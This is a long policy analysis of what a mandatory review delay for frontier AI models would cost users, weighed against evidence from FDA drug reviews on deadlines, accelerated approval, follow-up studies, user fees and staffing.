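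The newest model may add little for many users. The investor Tunguz (2026) reported in August that 84% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to many different models, went to models that were not state of the art. The six most heavily used had about 77% of the best models' performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. OpenRouter probably attracts customers who shop around on price, so its usage may not represent that of large companies that buy directly from a developer. Tunguz also found that the best models still had an advantage in designing software and security systems, so a delay would presumably hurt users most in that work.

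### How far behind a delay would leave users

The gap between a new model and its predecessor depends on how fast models improve. METR measures this by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and uses the time they take as a measure of each task's length and difficulty. It then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's time horizon as the length at which that chance is 50%. The model itself usually finishes much faster than people do.

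Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If that pace holds, a delay of T months leaves users with models whose time horizon is shorter by a factor of:

2^(T ÷ 3.6)

The table applies this to four delays, including 8 and 12 months, the FDA's typical times for priority and standard reviews. The last column uses another scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index, found that the best score had risen steadily by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

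| Delay | Time horizon shorter by a factor of | Horizon available instead of 27 hours | Points behind on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 22 hours | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours | 3.5 |
| 8 months | 4.7 | 5.8 hours | 9.3 |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours | 14 |

Both columns measure much the same progress, but an 8-month delay looks enormous when measured by task length. On Epoch's index, it is a little more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which many users would consider a useful upgrade but hardly a different technology.

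The factors in the table depend on the doubling time, which seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of up to 10% in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the factor for an 8-month delay between 4.1 and 5.5. The horizons are much less certain, since a plausible systematic error in the human task times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

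Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models are now well past that range, so the tenfold gap in the last row probably represents more progress than a tenfold gap did when horizons were a few minutes.

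### Why task length is not social value

None of this gives B in dollars or lives, because that also depends on how a model's value grows with task length. Suppose the best models are worth $10 billion a month to society. If value were proportional to task length, a 3-month delay would leave people with models worth $5.6 billion a month, a loss of $4.4 billion a month. If each doubling of task length instead added $500 million a month, the same delay would cost about $420 million a month. Both assumptions fit the same METR trend, but the resulting losses differ about tenfold.

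METR warns against reading its measure as economic value. The tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can score most of the answers. The human completion times come from people new to the task, who take longer than someone who already knows the project. A model with an 8-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do a professional's day of work, which may involve colleagues, past decisions and unwritten goals.

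METR's November update also tested work that requires more judgment. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models came closer to the required standard than models from a year earlier. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, and warned that it might not extend to other work.

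Inside AI companies, models handle much shorter tasks than forecasts imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with task lengths extrapolated from METR's measurements. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. The ratios are hard to interpret because the companies' tasks differ from METR's, but slower growth would reduce what users lose from a delay. If useful task length doubled every 7 months, an 8-month delay would leave users behind by a factor of 2.2, less than half the factor in the table.

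### A later schedule is not always slower progress

Anthropic and OpenAI have lately released new versions of their models about every two months. According to Epoch AI's list of release dates, 73 days passed between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, 70 between 4.6 and 4.7, and 42 between 4.7 and 4.8. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 84 days after GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5 49 days after that.

How much a user would lose by missing one of these steps is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6. But the plausible range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR then had few tasks long enough to test it properly. If Opus 4.6 had been held back until its successor was ready, users might have missed almost no improvement or a very large one.

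A constant delay pushes back every release by the same amount, so new versions still arrive at the usual pace. With an 8-month delay, Opus 4.6 would have been the strongest publicly available Claude model in early December 2026.

A fixed delay has what economists call a level effect. If capability doubles every 3.6 months with or without the rule, a 3-month delay keeps the capability of released models below what it would otherwise be by a factor of 1.8. People lose some benefit for as long as the rule lasts, but they don't fall further behind.

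When a short delay affects only one company, users can switch to a rival's model that is almost as good. Such a delay may do society little harm, but the company may lose some of its best weeks of sales. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. Since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Claude Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days in 2026, nearly two-fifths of that median.

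A delay could also slow progress itself, which economists call a growth effect. For example, a developer that can't sell a finished model has less money for chips and researchers. The lost revenue would be limited if customers kept paying for the previous model and every competitor faced the same wait. Investors might also cover a short gap. The loss would be more serious for a company that had borrowed heavily, expecting to sell its next model immediately.

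Developers would also learn more slowly from their users, who find faults and uses that laboratory tests miss. If a company finished a new version every two months and release was delayed by eight months, it would finish four more versions before the public could try the first. It might repeat a mistake several times before hearing of it. A monitored release to some users during the review would restore part of this feedback.

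A delay would probably slow growth most if it restricted a model's use inside the company that built it. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better models supply more research labor, which increases total research effort and leads to better models. Making companies wait before using a new model in their own research would weaken this loop, while a rule that covered only public release would leave it running.

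This feedback loop already seems to be speeding up AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speedup. METR cautioned that much of its evidence had several plausible interpretations. Davidson adds that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit what extra research labor achieves. In that case, restricting internal use would slow progress less.

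Even a small slowdown in growth eventually outweighs a fixed delay. Suppose a limit on internal use lengthened the doubling time from 3.6 to 4.5 months. After one year, time horizons would be shorter by a factor of 1.6, a smaller reduction than a 3-month delay in release would cause. After two years the factor would be 2.5, and after three years 4. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to slow the loop, so he would count some of this effect as harm avoided.

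If a rule delayed only public release by 8 months, a company could be working with models whose time horizons were nearly five times as long as those of the models available to everyone else. Outsiders would have less chance to notice problems, and the company's advantage over its customers would grow.

### What could make a delay worthwhile

Chilson's Out of Control argues that any safety evaluation should count the benefits it delays. This loss is easier to estimate if the delay is constant. Suppose AI tools will eventually prevent 5,000 deaths a month, and a rule delays every step toward that by 3 months. The people who die because of the delay would belong in Tabarrok's invisible graveyard. Once the benefit stops growing, their total levels off at 3 × 5,000, or 15,000, even if the rule stays in force for decades.

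The example assumes that lack of access to the newest model holds medicine back. A hospital still installing last year's model loses nothing if this year's is released a month late, and a drug discovered with AI must still go through years of trials. A regulator could also reduce the loss by letting medical researchers use a model during review, if the danger lay in some other use, such as hacking.

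For models that can find software flaws, whether delaying release does more harm than good may depend on who gets access first. Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in a widely used program, and the program's maker needs 30 days to write a fix and get customers to install it. Releasing the model to everyone at once would give attackers those 30 days to exploit the flaw. Giving defenders access 30 days before the public would let them finish the repair first, so the delay in public release would prevent harm.

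Even Chilson favors such a head start for defenders, and the June 2026 executive order allows one through its trusted partners. But a volunteer who maintains a small program, or a town that runs its own water system, may not be among those partners. If attackers already had a comparable tool, a delay would leave those defenders exposed for longer. H would then be negative, and the delay would do more harm than the lost benefits alone.

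A delay can also give people time to prepare for a danger that the review can't remove. For example, banks could strengthen their identity checks before a better voice-imitation model came out, and laboratories could screen orders more carefully for dangerous genetic material. But a secret review would give them no more warning than an immediate release, so a regulator that wanted this benefit would have to publish at least a summary of the model's abilities when the wait began.

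All of these benefits shrink if the same abilities are available from developers the rule doesn't cover. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. On June 16, 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2, which scored 152.7 on Epoch's index. The best American model on sale that day, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.3. If the United States had delayed every model by three months, the best American model available would have been GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.9. An eight-month delay would have erased the American lead, because the best model would have been GPT-5 Pro, at 150.5, which is slightly behind GLM-5.2 but well within the margin of error.

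A foreign substitute reduces both sides of the formula. Users lose less by waiting because they can switch to it, and the delay prevents less harm because criminals can switch too. American developers would still lose the sales. Foreign developers might also slow down if they had been learning from American models, for example by training on those models' answers, so the gap might close more slowly than these dates suggest. But unless they slowed down a lot, a delay much longer than four months would do little to keep a dangerous ability from anyone willing to download a foreign model.

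## Whether faster review lets more harm through

If a short review prevents nearly as much harm as a long one, a regulator should prefer the short one. The FDA's typical review shrank from more than two years in the 1980s to a year or less, so researchers could check whether the drugs it approved more quickly were more dangerous. They disagree, partly because the FDA doesn't choose drugs for fast review at random.

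### Before and after the 1992 law

The simplest check is to compare how often drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons before and after the user-fee law of 1992. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the rate had risen. According to HealthDay's *FDA Approving, Recalling Drugs at a Faster Pace*, 1.56% of the drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 had been withdrawn by the time of the report, compared with 5.34% of those approved from 1997 to 2000. The FDA replied that the rates for the eight years before the law and the eight years after it were almost the same, at 3.1% and 3.5%. The official who led the audit answered that comparing such long periods hid the recent trend.

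Researchers at Tufts University agreed with the FDA. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Study Shows Faster Approval Does Not Affect Safety* (2005) reports that they counted 7 withdrawals among 217 drugs from the 1980s (3.2%) and 11 among 311 later ones (3.5%). Neither side's figures can settle much, because so few drugs were withdrawn. Three more withdrawals in the later group would have raised its rate to 4.5%.

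New boxed warnings, the most prominent safety warnings on a drug's label, are more common than withdrawals, so researchers have more cases to study. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) reports that 26.7% of drugs approved after the law later received a boxed warning or left the market, up from 21.2% before it. But doctors and regulators also got better at detecting side effects over those years, so some of the increase might have happened even if reviews had stayed slow.

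Other researchers compared individual drugs. The economist Mary Olson found that serious adverse reactions, including hospitalizations and deaths, were more common with drugs that were reviewed faster, according to AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*. Olson added that this risk has to be weighed against the drugs' benefits. Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, studied drugs launched in the United States from 1992 to 2002. After accounting for how novel each drug was and how long after its foreign launch it reached Americans, they found no association between the length of the FDA's review and the number of serious adverse events.

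### Why fast and slow reviews are hard to compare

The FDA gives its fastest reviews to drugs for serious conditions. The patients who take those drugs are sicker, and they and their doctors accept harsher side effects. A simple comparison with other drugs can therefore make faster review look harmful even when it isn't.

Suppose that the length of a review has no effect on safety, and that 40% of drugs for grave diseases and 20% of other drugs turn out to have safety problems. If 80 of every 100 drugs reviewed quickly are for grave diseases, 36 of the 100 will have problems (80 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.2). If only 30 of every 100 drugs reviewed slowly are for grave diseases, 26 will have problems (30 × 0.4 + 70 × 0.2). Fast review would appear to add ten problem drugs per hundred, but the whole difference would come from the larger share of drugs for grave diseases.

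The bias can also run the other way. Reviewers can finish quickly when the evidence is clear, and they tend to take longer when something about a drug worries them. This puts the worrying drugs among the slow reviews and makes faster review look safer than it is. Statistical controls for the disease and the drug's novelty help with the first bias, but researchers can't easily control for a reviewer's doubts.

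### Approvals just before a deadline

Daniel Carpenter, who later wrote *An FDA for AI?* with Ezell, tried to avoid this problem by studying review deadlines. After 1992 the FDA risked losing fee income if it missed too many deadlines, so its staff had a reason to hurry as each one approached. In a 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They reported severe safety problems, meaning a new boxed warning or a withdrawal, in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

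The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five boxed warnings but said the agency's own records had missed many too, and he published a 151-page memo and the raw data. After the corrections, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others had severe problems, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Those percentages amount to about 13 and 11 drugs. At the lower rate, about 4 of the 88 near-deadline drugs would have had severe problems, so the difference is roughly nine drugs over 13 years.

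*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) first tested whether deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions. Using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, it estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month that the drug was still under review. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Approvals showed no such peak before the law. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10 in 1997, approvals in the tenth month jumped. This is strong evidence that the deadlines, and not just the difficulty of the applications, determined when the FDA acted.

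The evidence on safety is weaker. Among 337 drugs from 1993 to 2007, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the effect could be small or very large.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when the FDA settles the label and decides how to communicate the risks. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, agency staff complained that they had too little time at that stage. The FDA was also less likely to consult an advisory committee once it had deadlines. That may matter, because the agency usually follows its committees' advice and tends to be more cautious than they are when it disagrees, according to *Factors influencing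 FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*.

Two features of the study are evidence against the objection that troublesome drugs may simply take until the deadline to review. The comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which were presumably even harder to review. Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that took equally long to review before 1992, when there was no deadline, and got similar results.

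Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, on the FDA's side, wrote in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they cleaned the data and added controls, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had a stake in the result, as did Carpenter. The sample contains so few dangerous drugs that reclassifying a handful or adding a plausible control can make the effect appear or disappear.

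### Ten years of safety events

A third study, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017), found a smaller deadline effect. The team followed all 222 novel drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years, and counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications. They found 123 events, only three of them withdrawals, affecting 71 of the drugs (32%).

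The next table compares how often these events occurred in drugs with and without a given feature, after adjustment for the other features.

| Feature | Relative rate of safety events | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a psychiatric disease | 3.78 | 1.77 to 8.06 |
| Accelerated approval | 2.20 | 1.15 to 4.21 |
| Biologic | 1.93 | 1.06 to 3.52 |
| Approved near the deadline | 1.90 | 1.19 to 3.05 |
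| Review shorter than 200 days | 0.46 | 0.24 to 0.87 |

The last two rows show opposite associations, but both can apply to the same drug because a six-month deadline falls before day 200. A priority drug approved on day 175 is both near its deadline and quick. In a model of this kind the two rates multiply, and 1.90 × 0.46 is about 0.87, so such a drug should have slightly fewer safety events than one with neither feature. Carpenter and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since priority review made no statistically significant difference to any of the safety outcomes in their study, although it gave the FDA a much shorter deadline.

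So these studies don't show that a short timetable is dangerous in itself. Any danger seems to come from hurrying to meet the deadline, whenever that falls. But the favorable figure for short reviews doesn't prove that speed is safe, because the clearest applications probably finish first. The type of drug also matters. Fricker reported that 60% of the psychiatric drugs had a safety event, compared with 21.4% of the drugs for cancer and blood diseases. Cancer and blood disease drugs often get fast reviews, and regulators may have put these drugs' worst effects on the label at approval.

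More safety events don't always mean more harm, because a regulator that watches its drugs closely will issue more warnings than one that doesn't. Downing told Brennan (2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*) that the analysis could not show whether the "right number" of events had been found.

Half of the affected drugs had their first event more than 4.2 years after approval. Reviewing the same trial data for another two months would probably have revealed few of these dangers, because most of the evidence did not yet exist. Grabowski and Wang make a similar point about side effects too rare to appear in trials, and argue that the FDA should put more resources into monitoring drugs already on sale.

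### Approval on provisional evidence

Shortening the review is different from accepting less evidence. Expedited programs often accept less evidence because, as *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes, they let companies win approval with fewer and shorter trials. Accelerated approval is the clearest case, because it rests on a surrogate endpoint until later studies confirm a benefit. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues found that more than one in ten new drugs approved since 1992 took this route.

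In the Downing study, these drugs had more than twice the rate of safety events. Part of the difference may still reflect the severity of the diseases they treat, but having less evidence at approval is a plausible cause. Small or short trials are more likely to miss side effects that are rare or take time to appear, and a longer review can't make up for that.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 new cancer drugs that received this provisional approval from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later converted 33 of them (63%) to traditional approval, 11 (21%) left the market, and the other 8 (15%) still had provisional approval.

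The FDA took some later safety action on 36 of the 52 cancer drugs, or 69%. This figure can't be compared with the 32% that Downing and colleagues found, because most of these actions added ordinary warnings to the label, which their study did not count. Boxed warnings, safety communications and safety withdrawals affected at most 12 of the cancer drugs, or 23%. Only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. The other withdrawals presumably happened because the company could not confirm a benefit or no longer wanted to sell the drug. For these cancer drugs, the larger risk of early approval was that patients would take a drug that didn't help them, perhaps instead of one that would have.

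Whether this was worthwhile depends on how much the 33 successful drugs helped patients in the years before confirmation and how much the other 19 harmed them, which the counts alone don't measure. The counts do show that a regulator can grant provisional approvals and later withdraw a fair share of them. Critics of approval sometimes overlook this when they treat a wrong refusal and a wrong approval as the only two possible mistakes.

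### Follow-up that never arrives

The value of a provisional approval depends on the study that follows it. For drugs the FDA approved in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of 85 follow-up studies five years later, according to a count by Moore and Furberg that Carpenter and Ezell cite.

FDA staff gave a much more reassuring figure, writing in a passage quoted by The People's Pharmacy that 88% of required studies were progressing on their original schedules as of fiscal 2015. Both figures can be right, because a study due in 2020 could have barely begun in 2015 and still be on schedule, without yet giving doctors any results. The FDA also acknowledged that it had never fined a company for failing to complete a required study.

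Congress had already tried to fix this with a 2007 law that gave the FDA power to require safety studies after approval and to order label changes, so the drugs in Moore and Furberg's sample came to market under the stronger rules. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes an analysis of 560 drugs that found no significant change in the overall time to a drug's first safety action after the law, although some kinds of action came earlier.

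A December 2022 law took a different approach to accelerated approval. It lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before the drug goes on sale, makes companies report on the trial's progress every six months, and gives the agency a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug whose benefit is not confirmed. The first provision is probably the most useful, because the FDA can demand the trial while the company still needs its approval. Recruiting patients is also easier before a drug is on sale, when joining the trial may be their only way to get it.

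### A review in one or two months

The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher is the FDA program whose review time is closest to those proposed for AI. Makary, then commissioner, announced it in June 2025. It aimed to review products in 1 or 2 months instead of 10 to 12 if they served a national priority, such as responding to a health crisis, making drugs more affordable or moving production to the United States.

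By November 2026, the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the products, according to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. The program saved eight months or more for several of them. Reviews usually take 10 to 12 months, which suggests that these took no more than about two to four. That is very fast for the FDA, but it may not have met its target.

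Several things made this possible. Voucher holders got more contact with FDA staff and rolling review, which gave reviewers a head start. After the review team made its recommendation, a council of senior officials from different fields discussed the product, though the relevant FDA center still made the final decision. Some products also took less work to review than a wholly new drug. One of the 12 was a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy.

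Officially, voucher products had to meet the same standards as any others, but several people who had run drug reviews doubted that the timetable allowed this. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called it almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. Richard Pazdur, who briefly led the drug center in 2025, called the program's emphasis on speed "sophomoric" and said it should aim for efficiency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* (2026).

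It is far too early to tell whether they were right. The program was less than 18 months old in November 2026, and the typical first safety event in Downing and colleagues' study came more than four years after approval. At the rate in that study, three or four of the 12 approved products would have a safety event within a decade even if the FDA had reviewed them at its normal pace. Researchers will struggle to distinguish a modest increase from that baseline.

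The arguments over who got a voucher did more visible damage. Critics suspected the administration of favoring companies that had agreed to President Trump's demands for lower prices. FDA staff told reporters that the program had become a political tool, according to RAPS's *This Week* (2026). Newsday reported that agency leaders had contacted drug companies to offer vouchers, including one company that had never asked for one. It also reported that George Tidmarsh, the drug center's director until November 2025, declined to sign approvals under the program because he doubted its legality. The consumer group CSPI (2026) opposed the program because of both the politics and the danger of a rushed review.

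Makary resigned in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. In November, Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that the agency had shelved the program. The health department disputed this and said the FDA was still refining the program after a public hearing in June. McGovern reports that career scientists now oversee the remaining drugs' timetables. Two recent approvals did not go through the council. One was a pancreatic cancer drug that the FDA approved about as fast as its existing cancer programs normally would, so the voucher may have contributed little.

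The program is therefore better evidence that the FDA can decide within a few months than that it can do so safely. It also shows that giving faster review only to some applicants can invite favoritism. If a 30-day limit applied to every frontier model, regulators would at least not have to decide which developers deserved it.

### Releasing a model on conditions

Carpenter and colleagues' findings should worry anyone designing a 30-day review of AI, even if the effect is smaller than they estimated. A regulator that loses money or is embarrassed whenever it misses a deadline may approve a model on the last day without resolving its doubts. One remedy is to let examiners extend the review once, for a short fixed period, if they publish a specific reason. Another is to settle early how the developer will monitor the model and warn users, because FDA staff said they ran out of time at the end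 of reviews.

The drug record also supports putting more effort into monitoring after release. A popular AI model may reach millions of people in its first week, so common faults should emerge much faster than a drug's side effects. Officials acted against Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. But someone has to be looking for problems, and criminals who misuse a model will try to hide it.

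How much harm a missed flaw does depends on how long people keep using the model:

Harm = h × (D + W)

Here h is the harm per month, D is the number of months before anyone discovers the flaw, and W is the number of months from discovery until the model is out of use.

For a model hosted on its developer's own servers, W can be almost zero. If the flaw does $10 million of harm a month and takes two months to discover, the total harm is $20 million. If the model were open-weight and people kept running it for two more years, the total would be $260 million.

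Suppose one more month of testing before release would have a one in five chance of finding and fixing the flaw. That month would prevent an average of $4 million of harm for the hosted model and $52 million for the open-weight one. If the wait cost users $10 million, it would be worthwhile only for the open-weight model. This is the best argument for giving hosted models a short provisional review and open-weight models with dangerous abilities a longer one.

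Some harms can continue after a hosted model is switched off. Attack code it has already written still works, and a thief who copied the parameters can keep running them. Withdrawal also hurts people who have come to rely on the model, as Fable's users found. A developer can reduce that disruption by keeping the previous version available, and a regulator that knows customers have a fallback may be more willing to act.

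Under an AI version of accelerated approval, a regulator might let a developer release a hosted model to a limited number of users based on test scores, and require data from actual use before a general release. Experience with the cancer drugs suggests that the regulator should expect to reverse many of these decisions. If it never does, either its first reviews are too strict or nobody is checking the results.

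Developers would need a stronger incentive to deliver follow-up data than drug companies have had. A regulator could make permission for a hosted model expire after, say, 90 days unless the developer has delivered the promised data. A late developer would then lose sales without the regulator having to begin a withdrawal. Permission should continue if the data arrived on time and the regulator was slow to read them.

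Permission that expires gives a developer a reason to finish its study only while the model is worth selling. Customers move to new models within weeks, so a developer might let permission for an old one lapse and never finish the study. The regulator could prevent this by refusing to approve the developer's next model until the study was complete. It could do the same with developers of open-weight models, for which expiry would have little effect. This wouldn't work on a developer with no next model planned, so the regulator has to get its evidence from that developer before the release.

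## What an agency needs to review on time, and which firms bear the cost

A regulator needs enough staff to meet a 30-day limit and to read follow-up data before a permission expires. The FDA didn't have enough in the 1980s, so the 1992 law made drug companies pay for more reviewers in return for review deadlines.

### Money in exchange for deadlines

Companies had good reason to accept the fees, because a faster review gives them more time to sell a drug before its patent expires. Olson, the economist who linked faster reviews to more adverse reactions, estimated that review speed rose by 50%.

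More staff probably explain much of that gain. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications submitted from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added. The amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers. According to HealthDay, staffing had been rising for about five years before the fee law took effect. Congress could therefore probably have achieved much of the same speed with public money, but it is doubtful that it would have. From fiscal 2021 to 2026, its own funding for the whole FDA rose by about 2%, while fee revenue rose by more than 30%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget*.

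Extra staff can't keep shortening reviews by 3.3 months per hundred people, since at that rate another 400 would cut today's standard review to nothing. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress* shows that the drug review program grew from 4,461 staff-years in fiscal 2021 to 5,153 in fiscal 2025. The median standard review stayed close to 12 months in most of those years. Once an agency is meeting its deadlines, more staff may let it handle more work or be more careful, but they don't seem to make it faster.

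### What one application takes

The FDA spends an average of 7,849 staff hours on an application for a novel drug or biologic, according to the FDA's latest performance report. It counts 2,080 hours as one staff-year, so one application takes:

7,849 ÷ 2,080 = 3.8 staff-years

About four people could do that work in a year. To finish in one month, the agency would need about 45 people working on it full-time, though some parts of the work might have to wait for others. An application for a drug with an old ingredient takes 2,922 hours, or 1.4 staff-years.

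At the FDA's average of $236,465 per staff-year, a novel application costs about $890,000 to review. Dividing the program's whole cost by its staff-years gives about $341,000 per staff-year, which raises the cost of the review to about $1.3 million. The application fee is much larger than either figure. In fiscal 2027 a company pays $4,600,753 for an application that needs clinical data and half that for one that doesn't, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. It also pays $416,857 a year for most approved products. The FDA pools these fees to fund the whole program.

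Reviewing new applications is a small part of that program's work. In fiscal 2025 the FDA received 75 novel applications and 82 others. At the average hours for each kind, reviewing them would take about 400 staff-years, or 8% of the program's total. The rest goes to work such as handling changes to existing drugs, inspections, safety monitoring, management and advice to companies.

Giving advice is a large job by itself. In 2025 the FDA's drug center received more than 4,500 requests for meetings, or about 100 for every novel drug it approved. It also received more than 3,000 applications to begin human testing and about 12,300 detailed trial plans, called protocols. For about half of the meeting requests it accepts, the agency sends written answers instead of holding a meeting. Its deadlines for meetings and written answers range from 30 to 75 days, depending on the type of request.

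An AI regulator would get many similar questions from developers, such as whether an update counts as a new model or whether a planned test would be good enough. Waiting 60 days for an answer would delay a developer as much as a 60-day review, but the wait wouldn't appear in the published review times.

### What happened when the FDA lost staff

The FDA's drug center lost 746 people in the last quarter of fiscal 2025 and hired six. The biologics center lost 194 and hired four. These figures come from an Endpoints News analysis, summarized in The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. The drug center ended the quarter with 4,951 staff, so it had lost roughly one in eight employees. The program's staff-years still rose for the year, because most people who left in the summer had already worked for much of it and paid leave counts as time worked.

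Reviews mostly stayed on schedule. The FDA was meeting eight of its ten review goals for applications received in fiscal 2025. It missed the other two by one late decision each, one on a priority application for a drug with an old ingredient and the other on a resubmitted request for a new use.

The FDA's record on advice and other procedures was worse, but much of the trouble began before the departures. The agency was meeting 24 of 31 procedural goals, compared with 25 of 32 the year before. The table compares some of these goals, each of which has a target of 90%.

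| Task | On time, fiscal 2024 | On time, fiscal 2025 (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the most urgent meetings within 30 days | 79% | 79% |
| Hold meetings that have a 60-day limit | 80% | 83% |
| Send written answers that have a 60-day limit | 89% | 85% |
| Respond within 30 days to a company whose trial is on hold | 91% | 89% |
| Comment within 60 days on plans to test how people use a product | 72% | 86% |

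These results suggest that when time is short, an agency prioritizes its most visible deadlines and delays other work, though the FDA doesn't say how it set its priorities.

The damage may take longer to show. The FDA's figures stop at the end of September 2025, just after the worst quarter for staff departures. By then, the agency had decided only 22 of the 69 novel applications it had sorted into priority and standard reviews. The investment bank RBC found that 78% of approvals from July through December, including new uses of existing drugs, were on time, compared with 85 to 90% in the past. RBC blamed short staffing. Drugs submitted in 2026 also benefit from advice the FDA gave companies years earlier, so weaker advice now might not cause rejections until late in the decade.

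The FDA's leadership kept changing in 2026. The drug center had an acting director in January, and Makary resigned as commissioner in May. Approvals of novel drugs still rose that year. Experienced teams, fixed procedures and applications already under way can evidently keep an agency working through at least a year of disruption, but a new AI regulator would start without them.

The fees companies pay don't guarantee staff either. The FDA hired only 24 people in fiscal 2025, down from 100 the year before, toward the 352 it had promised in return for the current fees. Its unspent fees rose from $297 million to $414 million.

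### Whether fees buy influence

User fees covered 77% of the $1.76 billion the FDA spent on its drug review program in fiscal 2025. Michael Carome of the consumer group Public Citizen told POGO, which monitors government for waste and misconduct, that the fees have "tilted the agency more towards protecting the interests of industry". David Kessler, who helped create the fees as FDA commissioner, replied that the agency is stronger on balance, though he warned of "subtle biases".

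The FDA's fees give it little financial reason to approve any particular drug. A company pays when it applies, and the FDA keeps the money even if it refuses approval. Approval brings in an annual fee of $416,857, which is about 0.03% of the program's yearly fee revenue. A formula in the law also sets the total that the FDA aims to collect, so over time more products lower the fee for each one rather than increase the agency's revenue.

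The industry gains more influence when the law comes up for renewal. The fees lapse unless Congress extends them every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms with the companies it regulates. The current law expires on September 30, 2027, and talks on the next one are under way, according to *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026) by BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association. The industry can press for shorter deadlines and more meetings in these talks, though a company can't buy an approval. Patient groups also take part, but their members don't pay the fees.

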